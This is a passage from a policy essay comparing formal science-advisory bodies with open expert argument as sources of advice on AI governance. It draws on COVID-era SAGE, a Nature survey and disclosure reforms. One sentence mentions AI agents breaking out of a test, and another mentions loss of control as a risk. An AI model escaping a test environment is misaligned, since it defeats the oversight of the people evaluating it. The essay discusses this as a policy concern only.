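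On the day the panel published the brief, 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, declared that AI must remain under human direction. Guterres welcomed both the brief and the declaration. Governments seldom agree on a text like this in a few hours, so the published brief is unlikely to have caused the declaration. The panel could have influenced it earlier through its July report or drafts of the brief.

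Successful advice can also be invisible. Peter Gluckman, formerly chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, told Nature that private advice commonly leads a government to drop an idea quietly. A researcher who counts laws and speeches would miss this effect, whether the advice came from a chartered committee or a friend.

### How satisfied are specialists with science advice?

Formal advice has a poor reputation even among the people who provide it. In 2024 Nature surveyed science-policy specialists around the world. Of the respondents, 80 per cent called their country's system of science advice poor or patchy, 70 per cent said governments did not use such advice routinely, and 78 per cent thought science advisers lacked influence. They blamed both sides, with 80 per cent saying policymakers did not understand science well enough and 73 per cent saying researchers did not understand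 how policy works.

The sample limits what these figures can show. Nature sent the survey to about 6,000 people, most of them on the mailing list of an international network for science advice, and 389 answered. This is a response rate of about 6.5 per cent, and dissatisfied people may have been keener to reply. If a share p of those invited had a low opinion of their system, and they were twice as likely to answer as the others, their share of the answers would be

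2p / (2p + (1 − p)).

This equals 80 per cent when p is about 67 per cent, so the true figure for the people on the list could be two-thirds, which would still be a majority. If the dissatisfied were four times as likely to answer, it would be only half.

Only 249 of the 389 respondents to Nature's survey named their country, and 113 of those were from high-income countries, where the regulators closest to most frontier AI developers work. The term "patchy" also covers advisory systems that work well on some subjects. Most importantly for AI, Nature asked about science advice in general and did not ask respondents to compare it with what governments learn from lobbyists, newspapers or friends. The survey is good evidence that many specialists want better institutions, but it can't show that informal channels serve governments any better.

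### SAGE and Independent SAGE

Britain had both official and self-appointed scientific advisers on the pandemic. In mid-2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, and other scientists founded Independent SAGE because they were worried about the lack of transparency at SAGE, the official group. Some scientists also thought SAGE lacked experts in certain disciplines and failed to point out when government policy contradicted the evidence. Independent SAGE broadcast public briefings for more than three years and suggested policies, such as ways to reopen schools safely.

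Deenan Pillay, who chaired the group for two years, says its recommendations broadly agreed with SAGE's published reports. He thinks it complemented SAGE by dealing with the public. Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, thinks the group often "delegitimized SAGE, and in the process, science advice itself" by challenging the government's advice. He says even members of Parliament confused the two.

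Both men could be right, because two groups can agree on most of the science while the public and politicians lose track of which one is official, especially when their names are similar. But neither man offers a measurement of what politicians believed or which decisions changed. Pillay also had reason to defend the group he had chaired. Researchers could learn more by comparing when each group recommended a measure, what evidence it had at the time, and what ministers then did.

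Susan Michie, a member of SPI-B, was frustrated that the group could only answer policymakers' questions and never learned whether its answers had been useful. Independent SAGE, which was outside the official process, could raise any question it liked. An AI committee limited to answering ministers' questions could not have warned them about agents breaking out of a test until someone in government asked about it.

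Self-appointed advisers can operate without weakening official ones. In the Philippines, OCTA Research became a leading source of advice during the pandemic. One of its members attributes the group's influence to its range of expertise, which included physicians, economists and a media specialist, and to its care not to threaten politicians' credibility in public. But advisers who avoid embarrassing politicians may also hold back criticism that the public needs to hear.

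An "Independent SAGE" for AI would have less public evidence to work with than the British group had. Much of the evidence on COVID-19 was public, so outside scientists could check official claims about infections and deaths, but outsiders can't check claims about an unreleased AI model in the same way. Such a group could criticise a panel's reasoning and choice of topics, as Dignum and her colleagues have done. For evidence about the newest systems, it would depend on leaks, former employees or evaluators such as METR.

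### Stronger institutions or more open argument?

One argument for stronger institutions is fairness between countries. Politicians in Washington and London can meet the heads of frontier developers, but most of the 193 UN member states have no frontier developer and few people who could evaluate such a company's claims. A common report gives all of them the same starting point. Institutions also last longer than personal relationships. Specialists told Nature that a trusted route for advice often disappears when the government changes.

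Established procedures can also prevent abrupt decisions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise officials for imposing and then lifting the suspension at their own discretion, without a process set out in law. A technical body with access to the models could have given the department a documented reason to suspend them or leave them alone, though the department might still have ignored its advice.

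Supporters of open argument can answer that official experts make mistakes and are slow to notice their own blind spots. Critics outside the UN panel, not its members, publicly pointed out that declarations of interest were missing. Open argument also lets people advance a claim before most of their colleagues accept it. This matters for AI because policymakers may get clear evidence only when it is too late to act, which the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". If governments had listened only to consensus reports, they would have heard less about loss of control while it was still a fringe idea.

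But in open argument, people can win attention through money, fame or striking phrases as well as good evidence, and politicians can pick the expert who agrees with them. Pielke suggests that official bodies should invite outside voices in once they become influential enough, and Pillay agrees that science advice should include a wider range of experts. This would help with prominent critics but do little for a knowledgeable engineer or call-centre worker whom no journalist has interviewed.

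Formal advisory bodies have the stronger case on access to evidence, continuity and equal treatment of countries. Outside critics are better placed to question which problems an advisory body studies and whom it leaves out. An advisory body could keep much of the value of open argument by publishing its members' separate estimates and replying to critics, but it could not replace critics who are free to choose their own subjects.

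### Which remedies would help?

The easiest way for advisory bodies to improve is to report faster, and some have begun to do so. The US academies' reports typically took 18 months. If AI time horizons double every four months, a figure measured at the start of that period would be too low by a factor of more than 20 by the end. During the pandemic, the academies finished some reports in a few weeks. After a school shooting in Finland in 2024, researchers summarised the evidence on bullying and violence in less than a week, and the government kept asking for more summaries of this kind.

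Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel's working groups publish reports twice a year, with extra reports on urgent topics. Each would appear first as a public draft and become final after wider consultation. The panel's thematic briefs resemble the extra reports. The draft stage would show policymakers how much checking a finding has had and let outside experts correct it. It would not give the panel new evidence, so a fast report could still repeat what a company had chosen to release.

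Better disclosure by the panel would also take little effort. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. They want the UN to publish every AI panel member's interests and to require members to stand aside when they have a conflict. Standing aside matters more than disclosure when the panel discusses a member's employer or its competitor, because readers who know about a conflict still can't tell how it affected the text.

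The European Commission has experts in a field collect the evidence and a separate group of seven scientific advisers make the policy recommendations. For AI, this division would let company scientists explain how their models work without proposing the rules for their own employers. They could still influence the recommendations through the evidence they provided or left out, so the advisers would need other sources too.

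Legislatures could also hire more technical staff. Few British MPs have an aide with time to study AI, and donors with views on the subject pay for some of the fellows who advise Congress. Permanent staff serving the whole legislature could examine a lobbyist's claim the same afternoon, and donors would have no part in choosing them. But they would need regular training to keep up, and salaries competitive with those at AI companies. They would also be vulnerable to politics. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose, but stopped funding it in 1995.

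Briefings are the channel outsiders can see least, and disclosure rules would make them more visible. A legislature could require members who hold a briefing on AI legislation to publish the speakers' names, employers and main funders, and any written material, within a month. Rival experts could then respond to claims they would otherwise not hear. The rule would need exceptions for classified information and for whistleblowers, who might give their names to an ethics office instead.

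The EU already requires some disclosure of this kind, which allowed Corporate Europe Observatory to count the European Commission's meetings on AI. The register made the companies' advantage visible but did not remove it, and it contains little information about what people discussed. Publishing the material from each briefing would do more to help experts check the claims, although a lobbyist who wanted to avoid scrutiny could still make the argument at a private dinner.
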